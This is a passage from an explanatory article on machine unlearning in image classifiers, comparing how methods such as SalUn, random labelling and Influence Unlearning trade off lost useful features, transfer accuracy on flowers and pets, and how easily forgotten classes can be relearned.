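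The missing features mattered for new tasks. Dolgova and colleagues froze each network and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower:

| Network | Retrained features missing | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence Unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4% |
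| Random labelling | 0.160 | 75.5% |

SalUn is a version of random labelling that changes only the weights most important to the forgotten data. Accuracy generally fell as more features went missing, but NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained data, reached 84.4% accuracy despite missing slightly more features than SalUn.

To test whether the missing features caused the loss, Dolgova and colleagues added them back to the SalUn networks. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on recognising pet breeds, a second task, whereas adding random features did not. So making a network forget a class can also remove features that retraining would have kept and that later tasks need. The experiment didn't identify what these features respond to, although they may include texture detectors, which could help in recognising petals and fur.

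### Limiting damage or preventing recovery

Influence Unlearning is at one end of the trade-off. In the transformer, it kept nearly all the features useful for flowers, but it also left the network's features very close to the original's. Dolgova and colleagues trained new output layers on the retained classes and half of the forgotten images, then tested them on all the forgotten images. The network treated with Influence Unlearning behaved like the original and unlike those treated with other methods, as one would expect if it and the original both had features that made the forgotten classes easy to relearn.

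More damage doesn't guarantee better forgetting. Random labelling lowered the transformer's score on flowers by about 15 points, yet in Gao and colleagues' ResNet-18 it left the forgotten class almost fully recoverable on CIFAR-10. The two results come from different networks and different amounts of forgotten data, but they show that a method can do badly on either damage or forgetting.

How many shared features to keep depends on why the model has to forget. If someone has withdrawn their photographs, matching a network retrained without them is a sensible goal, and a stripe detector that the network would have learned from other pictures can stay. If the aim is to make a dangerous or illegal kind of picture impossible, matching a retrained network may not be enough, because anyone who can download the weights can train a new read-out. This worked fairly well even on Gao and colleagues'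 retrained network.

Making recovery harder than that requires removing features that the network would have learned from the retained classes anyway. UNSIR with class-mean outputs did this, and its average accuracy on the retained classes was only about three points below the retrained network's on both datasets. However, this average could hide much larger losses on the classes most similar to the forgotten one, as it did for couches, and it doesn't measure the loss of features that later tasks might need.
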